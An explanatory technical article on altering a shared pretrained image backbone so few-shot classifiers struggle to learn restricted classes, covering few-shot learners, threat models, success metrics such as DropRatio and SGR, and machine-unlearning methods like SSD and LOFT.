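# Altering a Shared Pretrained Backbone So That Few-Shot Classifiers Cannot Learn Restricted Classes

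## Few-shot learning on a shared backbone, and what it means to restrict a class

A backbone is a pretrained neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's features. Companies and research groups publish backbones, and other people build image classifiers on top of them. Because the backbone already extracts useful features, adding a new class often takes only a handful of labelled images. Building a classifier from so little data is called few-shot learning.

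That ease can also cause harm. Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024), in *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, give the example of someone quickly training a model on human subjects, which raises privacy problems. They ask whether a publisher could alter a backbone before release so that it becomes a poor starting point for learning certain classes, called restricted classes. Few-shot learning on all other classes, called permitted classes, should still work as before. The idea belongs to a wider family of methods called model immunization, which alter a model before release so that later adaptation to a chosen task works badly.

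### Backbone and head

A few-shot image classifier built on a shared backbone has two parts, the backbone and a head. The backbone $g_\theta$, a network with weights $\theta$, maps an image $x$ to a feature vector $g_\theta(x)$. In the small vision transformer used in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026), that vector has 384 entries. The head is a much smaller classifier that takes the vector and produces a score for each class. The usual method, described in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020), is to train a whole network on a large labelled dataset of "base classes", discard its final layer, and keep the output of the layer before it. Anyone with new classes then adds a new head in place of the old one.

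Few-shot learning is expected to work even for a class that was missing from the training data, because telling hundreds of base classes apart requires features that respond to things like fur, wheels and beaks, and a new class is usually a new combination of such things. This is not guaranteed. Bontonou and colleagues note that a new class may split a base class, merge several, or overlap with them irregularly, so accuracy can range from very bad to very good.

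When it does work, images of the new class land close together in feature space and away from other classes, so the classifier only has to learn where they are. A simple model shows why five images help so much. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the features of a class scatter around a centre with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. The average of $K$ labelled images then estimates that centre with variance $\sigma^2/K$. A new image of the class has its own scatter, so its expected squared distance from the estimated centre is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/K)$ per direction. This is $2\sigma^2$ with one labelled image, $1.2\sigma^2$ with five, and $\sigma^2$ with infinitely many, so going from one image to five achieves 80% of the possible reduction.

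Accuracy depends on how large this scatter is relative to the gaps between classes. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) derives an error bound that depends on the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them. Galanti and György (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, prove that if the features of each class have nearly collapsed to a point, picking the nearest class centre gives a small error on new classes too, even with very few samples. Their proof assumes that old and new classes are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but real users may choose classes that violate this assumption.

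Current backbones cluster classes tightly. Bensaid and colleagues fitted a plain linear head to a frozen DINOv3, a backbone trained on unlabelled images. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 62.0% with one labelled image per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen. On the same features, several more elaborate methods for image-text models did not materially improve on a simple head. So the ability to learn a class from a few images comes mostly from the backbone, and a publisher might hope to remove that ability for only some classes by altering the backbone.

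### Tasks, support sets and query sets

Researchers measure few-shot learning on small standardised problems. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. The N × K labelled images form the support set, from which the user builds the classifier. Further images of the same classes form the query set, on which the classifier is then scored by its share of correct answers. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, for instance, use 10-way 4-shot tasks, so each support set holds 40 images. (The letters vary between papers, and some authors write "K-way N-shot" for the same thing.)

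One such task, with its support and query images, is called an episode. A typical evaluation draws classes at random, builds a classifier, scores it, and repeats this hundreds of times with fresh draws. In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) average their results over 1,000 episodes with 15 query images per class. They warn that accuracy varies a great deal between episodes, which the average conceals. A low score on restricted classes is therefore hard to interpret without the unaltered backbone's score on the same classes.

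### The prototype classifier

The simplest few-shot learner, meaning a procedure that turns a backbone and a support set into a classifier, is ProtoNet, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. It averages the support features of each class into a "prototype" and compares every query with the prototypes. Writing $S_k$ for the $K$ support images of class $k$:

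$$r_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_s \in S_k} g_\theta(x_s), \qquad p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert g_\theta(x) - r_k\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert g_\theta(x) - r_j\rVert^2\right)}$$

The second formula turns squared distances into probabilities, and the nearest prototype gets the highest one.

Suppose a 2-way 3-shot task has the classes heron and stork, and a toy backbone outputs two features. The three heron photographs have features (5, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 2), which average to the heron prototype (4, 2). The three stork photographs have features (0, 4), (1, 5) and (2, 3), which average to the stork prototype (1, 4). A query image has features (3, 3). Its squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 to the heron prototype and 4 + 1 = 5 to the stork prototype. The probability of "heron" is $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-5})$, about 95%.

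Now suppose an altered backbone puts the two prototypes at (2.5, 3) and (2.4, 3.2), with as much scatter around each as before, and the query again lands at (3, 3). The squared distances are 0.25 and 0.40, and the probability of "heron" falls to about 54%. The head still classifies this query correctly, but with that much scatter, nearly half of other heron photographs will land closer to the stork prototype. Shrinking the whole feature space would not cause these errors, because the scatter would shrink along with the gap and every query would keep its nearest prototype.

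ProtoNet is also a linear classifier on the backbone's features. When the squared distance is expanded, one term is the same for every class and drops out. This leaves the score $2r_k \cdot g_\theta(x) - \lVert r_k\rVert^2$, with weight vector $2r_k$ and constant $-\lVert r_k\rVert^2$. In the first version of the example, the heron score is 16 and the stork score is 13, and the difference of 3 matches the difference between the two squared distances. A user can therefore replace the weights that averaging produces with better ones fitted on the same features, as several of the other learners do.

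ProtoNet refers to both a classifier head and a training procedure. Snell and colleagues trained the network itself on thousands of sampled episodes so that averaging would work well. Their small four-layer network reached 49.4% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.2% on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of 100 classes. Guessing would give 20% on either task. Zheng and colleagues start ProtoNet from a pretrained backbone and then run this kind of training, so in their tests the backbone's weights keep changing after the defender has altered them.

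### The other learners

*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) introduces MetaOptNet, which replaces the averages with a linear support vector machine. The weights of this head are chosen so that the correct class outscores every other by a margin, as far as the support set allows. Averaging treats all features alike, whereas a fitted head can give more weight to useful features and less to noisy ones. The fitting problem has a single best solution, and a formula describes how that solution changes when the features change. Lee and colleagues use this formula to train the backbone through the fitted head.

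A linear probe is even simpler. The backbone stays frozen, the features are computed once, and a linear head is fitted to them by ordinary training. This takes very little compute. Bensaid and colleagues report that their version, which also uses class names, trains in an average of 0.1 seconds per dataset on one consumer graphics card, with the features already computed.

Full fine-tuning changes the weights of both the backbone and the head. Snell and colleagues warned that naively retraining a model on a few images would badly overfit to the accidents of those images, but Dhillon and colleagues found that a careful version does well. They attach a new head, initialise its weights to the normalised average support features, and then train the head and backbone together for 25 passes at a low learning rate. Even basic fine-tuning of a pretrained network beat many of the more sophisticated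 methods of the time. Full fine-tuning is a problem for a defender because a user who can change the backbone's weights might undo the defender's changes.

The remaining two learners work with CLIP, which *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarizes. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training on 400 million image-caption pairs brought matching pairs close together in a shared feature space. It can classify a picture without labelled images by encoding a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each candidate class and picking the sentence whose features are closest to the picture's.

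- CoOp, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, replaces the words around the class name with vectors (16 by default) that training adjusts on the support set. CLIP's own weights stay fixed. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets.
- Tip-Adapter, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, stores the features and labels of the support images. A query collects votes from the stored examples, with closer ones counting for more, and the method adds these votes to CLIP's text-based scores. This needs no training at all. With 16 images per class on ImageNet, the large benchmark of 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy from 60.3% to 62.0%, and a variant that also trains the stored features for 20 passes reached 65.5%.

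CoOp and Tip-Adapter normally leave CLIP frozen. Zheng and colleagues let both methods update CLIP's weights too, reasoning that a learner with a frozen backbone has little way to overcome damage inside it. This is a harder test of the defence than the published versions of the two methods would be.

With CLIP, the user can also draw on the class name. Bensaid and colleagues model a name as equivalent to $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ labelled images, where $\sigma^2$ is the scatter of the class's images and $\tau^2$ measures how far the name's features tend to fall from the centre of those images. They measure this ratio at four to eight for models trained like CLIP. A user with no photographs of a restricted class may thus start about as well placed as one with five, and a defender who alters only the geometry of the images addresses only part of the problem.

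### Who controls what

The defender is whoever publishes the backbone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, describe the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what each side knows and can do. Before release, the defender has full access to the weights, chooses data to represent the restricted task, and may simulate known ways of adapting the model. The defender releases the altered weights once and cannot intervene afterward. The user then chooses the images, the learner, the learning rate and the length of training, and may even modify the weights before training. The defender knows none of these choices in advance.

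In their main setting, Zheng and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that the defender knows which few-shot learner the user will run. That is a reasonable place to start research, but a publisher couldn't count on knowing this.

Poisoning the support images by planting corrupted pictures where users might pick them up does not help, because a user can still collect a few clean ones, as Zheng and colleagues point out. The defender can reliably change only the backbone.

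Li and colleagues list three requirements for the altered model, which carry over to few-shot classification as follows:

1. Restricted classes stay hard to learn. Whatever feasible data and training procedure the user chooses, the resulting classifier should do badly on them.
2. Existing performance holds. The altered model should still do the job it did before, such as classifying the images it was originally built for.
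3. Permitted new classes stay easy to learn, ideally as easy as with the original backbone.

A backbone with random weights would more or less satisfy the first requirement, and an unaltered backbone satisfies the other two. Meeting all three is difficult because classes share features. The features that separate herons from storks also help to separate other birds, so a defender who degrades them to restrict one class risks making the others harder to learn.

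The first requirement covers *any* feasible way of adapting the model, so one procedure that learns a restricted class is enough to refute it. The third requires only that a benign user with a sensible procedure succeed. An experiment can therefore give decent evidence that permitted classes remain learnable, but evidence that restricted classes are unlearnable applies only to the procedures someone tried.

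### Removing a class and preventing one

Zheng and colleagues aim to prevent anyone from later teaching the model a restricted class, which is easy to confuse with removing a class the model already recognises. They distinguish their task from machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

Removing a class from a classifier's outputs does not stop a user from teaching it again. For example, ImageNet includes a class for assault rifles. A publisher could delete that output from the head of an ImageNet classifier, and the model would never again predict "assault rifle". But the backbone would be unchanged and photographs of rifles would still cluster in feature space, so a user with five of them could compute a prototype and quickly restore the class. Unlearning methods go further and change the network's weights, but they too are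 usually tested on how the model behaves before anyone has tried to teach it anything.

Prevention concerns what the model can do after a user has adapted it, so it makes sense even for a class the original classifier never had as an output, where there is no answer to remove. Prevention and removal overlap in Zheng and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, because all the data splits there contain the restricted classes and CLIP can already recognise many classes from the name alone. When accuracy on a restricted class is lower after few-shot training on the altered CLIP, part of the drop may come from recognition that the alteration destroyed and the user did not fully rebuild, and part from the class being harder to learn. The difference hardly matters to a user with only five images, but it may matter a good deal to one with five hundred.

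## Setting the target and the measures of success

Before changing any weights, a defender has to turn a concern such as "weapons" or "faces" into a list of classes, a kind of task, and a numerical measure of success. These choices matter because the same altered backbone can look very successful on one measure and like a mediocre trade-off on another.

### One class or a group

Zheng and colleagues restrict groups of related classes, which they consider closer to real use than restricting isolated ones. On ImageNet they use ten groups of 38 classes, such as "device", "dog" and "vehicle", and restrict one group per experiment. On CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they use 20 groups of five. The "people" group, for example, consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman.

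Related classes share features, so the defender can damage more features when a whole group is restricted. If only assault rifles are restricted, the defender has to preserve the features of other guns, but if all guns are restricted, the defender can damage the features they share.

The drawback of grouping classes by meaning is that a group may not match the harm well. The "device" group contains the assault rifle, the cannon and the hunting bow, but also the cello, the grand piano and the candle. A publisher who restricted this group to hinder weapon recognition would also hinder the recognition of musical instruments.

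Restricting a group of classes also brings back the problem of shared features, because every ImageNet class outside the group counts as permitted, even if it closely resembles one inside. The "dog" group, for example, includes the beagle but not the golden retriever, so a defender who restricts it has to make beagles hard to learn while keeping golden retrievers easy to learn.

Zheng and colleagues measured this kind of spillover on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "bald" or "wearing hat". They restricted one of 12 attributes at a time and divided the loss on each other attribute by the loss on the restricted one. A ratio above 1 means that the restriction harmed the other attribute more than the target. They found it hard to obstruct blond hair without also obstructing brown hair, and found strong links between gray hair and baldness and between "no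 beard" and "young". A defender might not have guessed the last link. A trial like this can show which neighbouring classes to add to the restricted group, or which losses to accept.

### Which confusion counts as success

A restricted class can be hard to learn because a user cannot tell it from other restricted classes, or because a user cannot tell it from permitted ones. Suppose herons and storks are both restricted. One altered backbone might give all herons and storks nearly the same features, so that a user could not tell a heron from a stork but could still easily tell either from a sparrow. Another might scatter the features of herons and storks among those of permitted birds, so that a user could not pick them out at all.

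The harm determines which of these a defender needs. Someone building a rifle detector has to separate rifles from everything else. Someone identifying individuals already knows the pictures show faces and has to tell the faces apart.

Published experiments differ in whether they mix restricted and permitted classes in a task. When Zheng and colleagues alter a backbone against ProtoNet or MetaOptNet, each training task has one restricted class and four permitted ones, so the alteration targets the ability to tell a restricted class from permitted ones. Giving all 38 restricted devices the same features would not hinder the classifier in such a task, because only one device appears in it. Li and colleagues test tasks made up entirely of restricted classes, such as 196 car models or 102 kinds of flower, and measure whether a user can tell them apart. An alteration that prevents this may still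 let the user tell a restricted class from permitted ones.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments with CLIP mix the two, because the classifier picks from all classes at once. Suppose an alteration made the five "people" classes of CIFAR100 indistinguishable from one another and changed nothing else. The user's classifier would have to guess among the five labels, so accuracy on these classes would fall to about 20%, with no loss on the other 95. The alteration would look very successful, even though a user who only wanted to detect people could count any of the five labels as a hit and would have lost nothing. To catch this, a defender can also measure how often a restricted image receives *any* label from its own group.

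### Three separate sets of data

An experiment needs data for the defender, who alters the backbone; for the later user, who trains a few-shot learner on it; and for the final test. Zheng and colleagues keep these three sets disjoint. In their experiments with ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, the defender gets 70% of the images in each class, and the other 30% go to the learner and the test. They also split the permitted classes, using 70% to train the learner and 30% to test it. Restricted classes appear in the defender's data and in the test, but not in the learner's training data, because they are supposed to be new to the learner when they appear in the test's support sets.

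Each possible overlap would distort the result in its own way:

- If the defender and the test share images, the alteration may have spoiled the features of those particular photographs. Fresh photographs of the same class might still be easy to learn, so the defence looks stronger than it is.
- If the defender and the user share images, the defender has practised against the exact data that the user will bring. This also flatters the defence.
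- If the learner's training data and the test share classes, the learner has already studied those classes at length, and the test no longer measures few-shot learning. Restricted accuracy comes out too high, which makes the defence look weaker. Permitted accuracy comes out too high as well, which can mask damage to classes that are new to the user.

In the CLIP experiments, where every split contains every class, Zheng and colleagues separate only the images. They draw five images per class for the defender and another five for the user, and score the result on the dataset's own test images.

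Disjoint sets of images from one dataset still resemble each other more than a real user's images would resemble the defender's. Li and colleagues later found that changing the source of the images can weaken a defence. Information can also leak through tuning, because a defender who adjusts settings such as the learning rate while watching the test results will end up with settings that suit that test. Zheng and colleagues therefore reserve the first group of each dataset for tuning and leave it out of their averages.

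### DropRatio

The longer a defender goes on altering a backbone, the more accuracy tends to fall on restricted and permitted classes alike. A large restricted loss therefore means little until one knows what it cost. Zheng and colleagues propose the DropRatio, which divides one loss by the other:

$$\text{DropRatio@}\beta = \frac{\delta_{\text{restricted}}}{\delta_{\text{permitted}}}$$

Each $\delta$ is the accuracy of few-shot learning on the original backbone minus its accuracy on the altered one, in percentage points. To compare methods at the same drop in permitted accuracy, they save the backbone at many steps and choose the version whose drop is closest to $\beta$ points. They mostly set $\beta$ to 2, in which case a DropRatio of 5 means that accuracy fell by about 10 points on restricted classes and about 2 on permitted classes.

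A ratio of 1 means that the alteration damaged restricted and permitted classes equally. With ProtoNet and five images per class, the ratio was 0.05 for the "structure" group, which includes churches, castles and barns. At that ratio, if permitted classes lost 2 points, the restricted ones lost about a tenth of a point.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate their method with the device group. Accuracy on devices fell from 92% to 66%, a restricted loss of 26 points, while accuracy on the permitted classes in the example, birds and dogs, fell by no more than 3 points. The ratio of restricted to permitted loss is therefore at least 26/3, or about 8.7.

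That is a clear effect, but the example comes from the device group, which they reserved for tuning the method's settings. On the nine other ImageNet groups, the average DropRatio ranged from 2.40 to 13.40, depending on the learner and the number of images.

The ratio does not measure how well the classifier still works on restricted classes. In the example, the classifier makes about four times as many errors at 66% accuracy as at 92%, but it may still be good enough for someone who wants to sort a pile of photographs and check the results by hand. In a 5-way task, where guessing gives 20%, the alteration would have removed 26 of the 72 points above chance, or a little over a third. If permitted classes lose 2 points, the DropRatio is 5 whether restricted accuracy falls from 95% to 85% or from 35% to 25%, but the user still has a good classifier in the first case and almost nothing in the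 second.

The ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator, the permitted loss, is small. If restricted classes lose 10 points, the ratio is 5 when permitted classes lose 2 points, 20 when they lose 0.5, and 100 when they lose 0.1. It is undefined when they lose nothing and negative when their accuracy rises slightly. Measurement error also matters more when the permitted loss is small. An error of 0.3 points moves the ratio between about 4.3 and 5.9 when the permitted loss is 2 points, but between 12.5 and 50 when it is 0.5.

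Fixing the permitted loss at 2 points is meant to prevent this, but MetaOptNet's permitted loss never reached 2 points within the 200 steps that Zheng and colleagues ran, so they used the last step instead. With five images per class, MetaOptNet's average ratio was 13.40, against 2.40 for ProtoNet. Some of that difference may come from dividing by a smaller permitted loss, so the ratios alone don't show that MetaOptNet is more than five times as easy to obstruct. A report should give both losses in points next to the ratio, which would settle the question.

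Finally, the denominator is an average over permitted classes, so it can hide large losses on a few of them. The CLIP experiments on ImageNet have 962 permitted classes. A 2-point average loss could mean 2 points on each class, or 40 points on 48 classes and nothing on the rest. The second is quite possible if the damage falls on close neighbours of the restricted group. Someone building a classifier for golden retrievers will care about the loss on that class rather than the average.

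### Similarity gap ratio

The similarity gap ratio (SGR) comes from work on image generators. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, altered a text-to-image model so that further training would fail to teach it a chosen artist's style or object. They compared the generated images with reference images and computed how much of the similarity the alteration had removed. Li and colleagues use a general form that also works for classifiers:

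$$\text{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{altered}}}{U_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $U$ is the adapted model's performance on the restricted task, which for a classifier is accuracy. If adaptation reaches 40% from the original backbone and 30% from the altered one, the SGR is 10/40, or 25%. An SGR of zero means the alteration made no difference, and a negative SGR means the altered backbone was the better starting point.

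SGR avoids DropRatio's unstable denominator as long as the original backbone does reasonably well. When it does badly, a small loss in accuracy produces a large SGR. Li and colleagues tested CondNum, a method intended to make a linear probe learn slowly. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, average probe accuracy fell from 75.2% to 71.2%, and the SGR was 5.6. On a dataset of 196 car models, accuracy fell by almost the same number of points, from 11.7% to 7.8%, but the SGR was 35.6. The car classifier was not much of a threat even before CondNum, because its accuracy was already so low.

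SGR also ignores chance accuracy. If the 40% and 30% above came from a 5-way task, where guessing gives 20%, the alteration removed half of the accuracy above chance, but the SGR is only 25. Even a backbone that left the user guessing at random would have an SGR of only 50. With 196 classes, guessing gives about 0.5%, so correcting for chance hardly matters. SGRs from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

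SGR also depends on how long the classifiers have trained. Li and colleagues calculate it after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes through the data and average the results. On the flowers, the altered backbone had caught up with the original by 50 passes, with 78.7% accuracy against 78.1%. The average SGR was still positive, at 5.6, because the altered backbone had been behind earlier. The 5.6 therefore reflects a delay that a user could overcome by training for longer. Readers can see this because Li and colleagues print the accuracies beside the ratio.

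SGR's biggest weakness is that it measures only the restricted task. Zheng and Yeh tested versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes. Brief retraining brought the object back, and an image classifier then recognised it in 45.5% of generated images, averaged over ten objects. When the model was immunized first, the same retraining reached only 2.2%. Applying the SGR formula to these accuracies gives about 95, close to a perfect score. But the classifier's accuracy on *other* objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. Comparing the losses in the manner of DropRatio, 43.3 points on the target against 21.3 elsewhere, gives a ratio of only about 2. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this as a limitation.

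They also propose a companion measure, the relative similarity gap ratio. It compares images generated with and without immunization, once for other concepts and once for the target. A high value means that the other concepts changed less than the target did. Since this is again a ratio, it can't show whether they changed little. Similarities of 0.9 for other concepts and 0.45 for the target give 50%, and so do 0.6 and 0.3, although the other concepts fared much worse in the second case. (The relative immunization ratio, despite its similar name, concerns how slowly a linear probe learns from the features.)

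Each of these ratios has some use. DropRatio compares two methods fairly at the same loss of accuracy on permitted classes, and SGR is convenient for following one task as the user's training changes. But a defender should set limits in advance, in plain percentages, on the accuracy that restricted classes can reach and the accuracy that permitted classes can lose, with a separate limit for the permitted classes closest to the restricted ones.

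### What to compare the result with

The acceptable accuracy on restricted classes depends on what the user could have achieved otherwise. Four reference levels are useful, and each should be measured with the same support images and a learner that suits it.

Chance is the lowest accuracy to expect on a restricted class, and the unaltered backbone's accuracy is normally the highest. DropRatio and SGR both measure the drop from the unaltered backbone, but neither includes two baselines that lie between these levels. The first is training from scratch, where the user starts with random weights and has only the support images. If the altered backbone does better than this, it is still helping the user learn the restricted class. The second is a different public backbone. Suppose a rival backbone reached 88% in the device example. A user disappointed by the altered backbone could switch to the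 rival and lose 4 points compared with the original instead of 26. The gap between the original backbone and the best available substitute therefore limits the loss a defender can impose on such a user.

*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) gives an idea of how large these gaps can be. It compares ProtoNet and two related few-shot learners on eight datasets, with no pretraining, with pretraining on other classes from the same dataset, and with pretraining on a different dataset. One of the datasets is Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets and only 20 images of each character.

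On 5-way 1-shot tasks from Omniglot, pretraining on other Omniglot characters gave 62.3% accuracy. Pretraining on one of the seven other datasets, which ranged from other handwriting to medical images and photographs, gave 43.4% on average. Both are far above the 20% expected by chance, and the learners did much worse without pretraining. Across all their settings, same-domain pretraining added roughly 37 to 46 points on Omniglot and on four other datasets of written symbols and musical notation. On tasks like these, much of the accuracy therefore comes from pretraining, and a defender could try to remove it.

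How much accuracy a user could recover with a substitute backbone depends on the dataset it was pretrained on. On 20-way 5-shot tasks from Omniglot, same-domain pretraining reached 61.7% accuracy, while pretraining on other datasets reached between 45.5% and 72.6%, so the best substitute beat the same-domain backbone by almost 11 points. A defender should compare against the best substitute a user could plausibly find, because comparing against the average one would make the restriction look more effective than it is. A user may not need much trial and error to find a good substitute. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues built a score for ranking candidate datasets before any pretraining on them, and the top-ranked dataset was typically within 1.4 points of the best.

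For photographs, same-domain pretraining added only 13.4 points on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR100, and 10.0 points on miniImageNet. Pretraining on a different dataset came within 2 to 3 points of same-domain pretraining on average, so a user who replaced an altered backbone with an average substitute would lose little accuracy. The experiments used images shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels, and a large modern backbone probably contributes much more than these did. Still, the backbone's contribution clearly varies between tasks, and a defender has to measure it for the specific restricted classes.

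In the experiments with ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, Zheng and colleagues' learner first trains on hundreds of other ImageNet classes, so its training photographs are of the same kind as the test photographs. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues argue that this arrangement makes few-shot learning look easier than it is for people who have no such data. Averaged over their eight datasets, same-domain pretraining added 33.4 points and pretraining on a different dataset added 23.8, so almost 10 points depended on having data from the right domain. A user who has only five photographs of a restricted class and no related dataset may therefore do worse than the ProtoNet and MetaOptNet experiments suggest, on both the original and the altered backbone.

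The number of labelled images also matters. When the backbone had been pretrained on a different dataset, further training on the support images added 3.8 points with one image per class and 10.2 points with ten. An ill-suited backbone therefore hinders users less when they have more data. An altered backbone is ill-suited on purpose, so a defender who tests it with only one image per class may overestimate how much it will hinder someone who has ten.

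## Unlearning the restricted classes, and why it may not stop few-shot learning

An obvious way to restrict a class is to remove what the backbone has learned about it, and machine unlearning already provides methods for this. Researchers developed them largely in response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining takes about as much computation as the original training, so unlearning methods are meant to approximate that model with much less.

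### Shrinking the weights a class depends on

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, introduce a method known as SSD. They reason that some weights matter a great deal to one class and little to the others, so shrinking those weights should remove the class and spare the rest. For a set of labelled images $S$, they measure the importance of weight $\theta_i$ by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is an average squared gradient:

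$$F_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A high value means that a small change to the weight would change the predictions on those images a lot. SSD computes this quantity on all the training images, $D$, and again on the restricted images, $R$. It leaves a weight alone unless $F_i(R) > \alpha F_i(D)$. If the weight passes that threshold, SSD shrinks it:

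$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(R)},\, 1\right)\theta_i$$

Foster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\lambda$ to 1 for a ResNet18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR100. With these settings, a weight that is 40 times as important for recognizing rockets as for the training data overall shrinks to a fortieth of its size, while a weight that is 8 times as important keeps its value. The procedure requires no retraining afterward and took about two minutes, compared with 30 minutes for retraining the network without rockets.

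The threshold limits how large a restricted group can be. The restricted images are part of the training data, so if they make up a share $p$ of it, $F_i(D)$ is at least $pF_i(R)$, and the ratio $F_i(R)/F_i(D)$ is at most $1/p$. This maximum is 100 for one CIFAR100 class and 20 for a group of five. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, the maximum is 10, so a threshold of $\alpha = 10$ selects no weights. A defender with a large group would have to lower $\alpha$ or compare the restricted images with only the permitted ones.

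SSD works well as an unlearning method. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the rocket class, the network's accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero and its accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights. Foster and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given image was in its training data. The attack flagged 93.4% of the rocket images as training data before unlearning and 2.2% afterward, close to the 1.0% for a network retrained without rockets.

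Both tests examine only the network's existing outputs, without trying to teach it rockets again. SSD also deliberately protects general features. Foster and colleagues want to remove whatever identifies a particular person while keeping the ability to recognise that a picture shows a person. A few-shot learner builds a new class largely from general features, so SSD may protect much of what the learner needs.

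### Removing a class with few images

SSD normally uses the full training set, which a defender may not have. *Attaining Class-Level Forgetting in Pretrained Model Using Few Samples* (Singh, Mazumder and Karim, 2022) addresses a publisher who has only limited data left and must remove classes that have become restricted for privacy or ethical reasons. Like SSD, the method first identifies the weights most relevant to the restricted classes. SSD then shrinks those weights once, whereas this method trains them further so that they lose the information about the restricted classes and serve the remaining ones. Singh and colleagues report that the resulting model performs about as well as one retrained on the complete data of the remaining classes and takes much less computation to produce.

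*Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2025) studies a setting with even less data, as few as four images for each forgotten or kept class. It also considers the case where some of the kept classes have no images. A publisher of a backbone is always in that position, because the permitted classes include ones that users have not thought of yet.

### Removing directions from the features

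A more recent method leaves the network's weights alone and filters its features. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, call it LOFT. They pass the training images through the network once and compute two covariance matrices, which record how the features vary: $\Sigma_R$ for the restricted images and $\Sigma_P$ for the rest. They then look for a smaller set of $s$ directions in feature space, the columns of a matrix $U$, that keeps little of the restricted variation and most of the permitted variation. If $a$ is the share of restricted variance that survives and $b$ the share of permitted variance that survives, LOFT minimises

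$$J(U) = a^2 + (1-b)^2, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top \Sigma_R U)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_R)}, \quad b = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top \Sigma_P U)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)}$$

Suppose a backbone has three uncorrelated features. The restricted images have variances 8, 1 and 1 on these features, and the permitted images have variances 1, 4 and 5. Keeping the last two features gives $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.9$ and $J = 0.05$. Keeping the first and third gives $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.6$ and $J = 0.97$, so LOFT would drop the first feature.

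Once it has found $U$, LOFT inserts the projection $UU^\top$ between backbone and head, so the head receives $UU^\top g_\theta(x)$ instead of $g_\theta(x)$. In a test on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Fang and colleagues removed four classes by reducing the features from 768 dimensions to 250. Accuracy on new images of those classes fell from 74.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on the others fell from 74.5% to 74.3%. Finding the projection took a quarter of a second once the features had been computed. On ImageNet, however, removing a single class lowered test accuracy on the other 999 by almost 7 points.

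LOFT is an especially clear example of how unlearning can succeed without hindering few-shot learning. Anyone who has the complete model can delete the projection and recover the original, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. To prevent this, they multiply the projection into the head's weights, so that there is no separate part to delete. But a few-shot user discards the head and keeps the backbone, which LOFT never changed. The user would therefore get the original features of every restricted class, and both losses in the DropRatio would be exactly zero.

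### Why a forgotten class can still be easy to learn

A defender could avoid that failure by choosing a method that changes the backbone. A deeper problem would remain, because unlearning aims to reproduce a model that never trained on the restricted class. Foster and colleagues judge a method by how closely it matches a retrained model, and they consider it a fault if accuracy on the removed class falls too low. They repeat an example from earlier work of a model that recognises other aircraft but labels a Boeing a mushroom. A model that had never trained on Boeings would not do that, so the mistake reveals that the class was removed.

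Few-shot learning, however, means learning classes that the backbone never trained on. In 2017, for instance, Snell and colleagues' small network reached 68.2% accuracy on classes kept out of its training, using five images per class. So even perfect unlearning could leave a class easy to learn from five images.

Perfect unlearning would put a restricted class in the same position as any other class that the backbone never trained on. But the backbone must keep permitted new classes easy to learn, and that will tend to make the restricted class easy to learn too. The defender therefore needs the restricted class to be harder to learn than an ordinary new class, which unlearning doesn't aim for.

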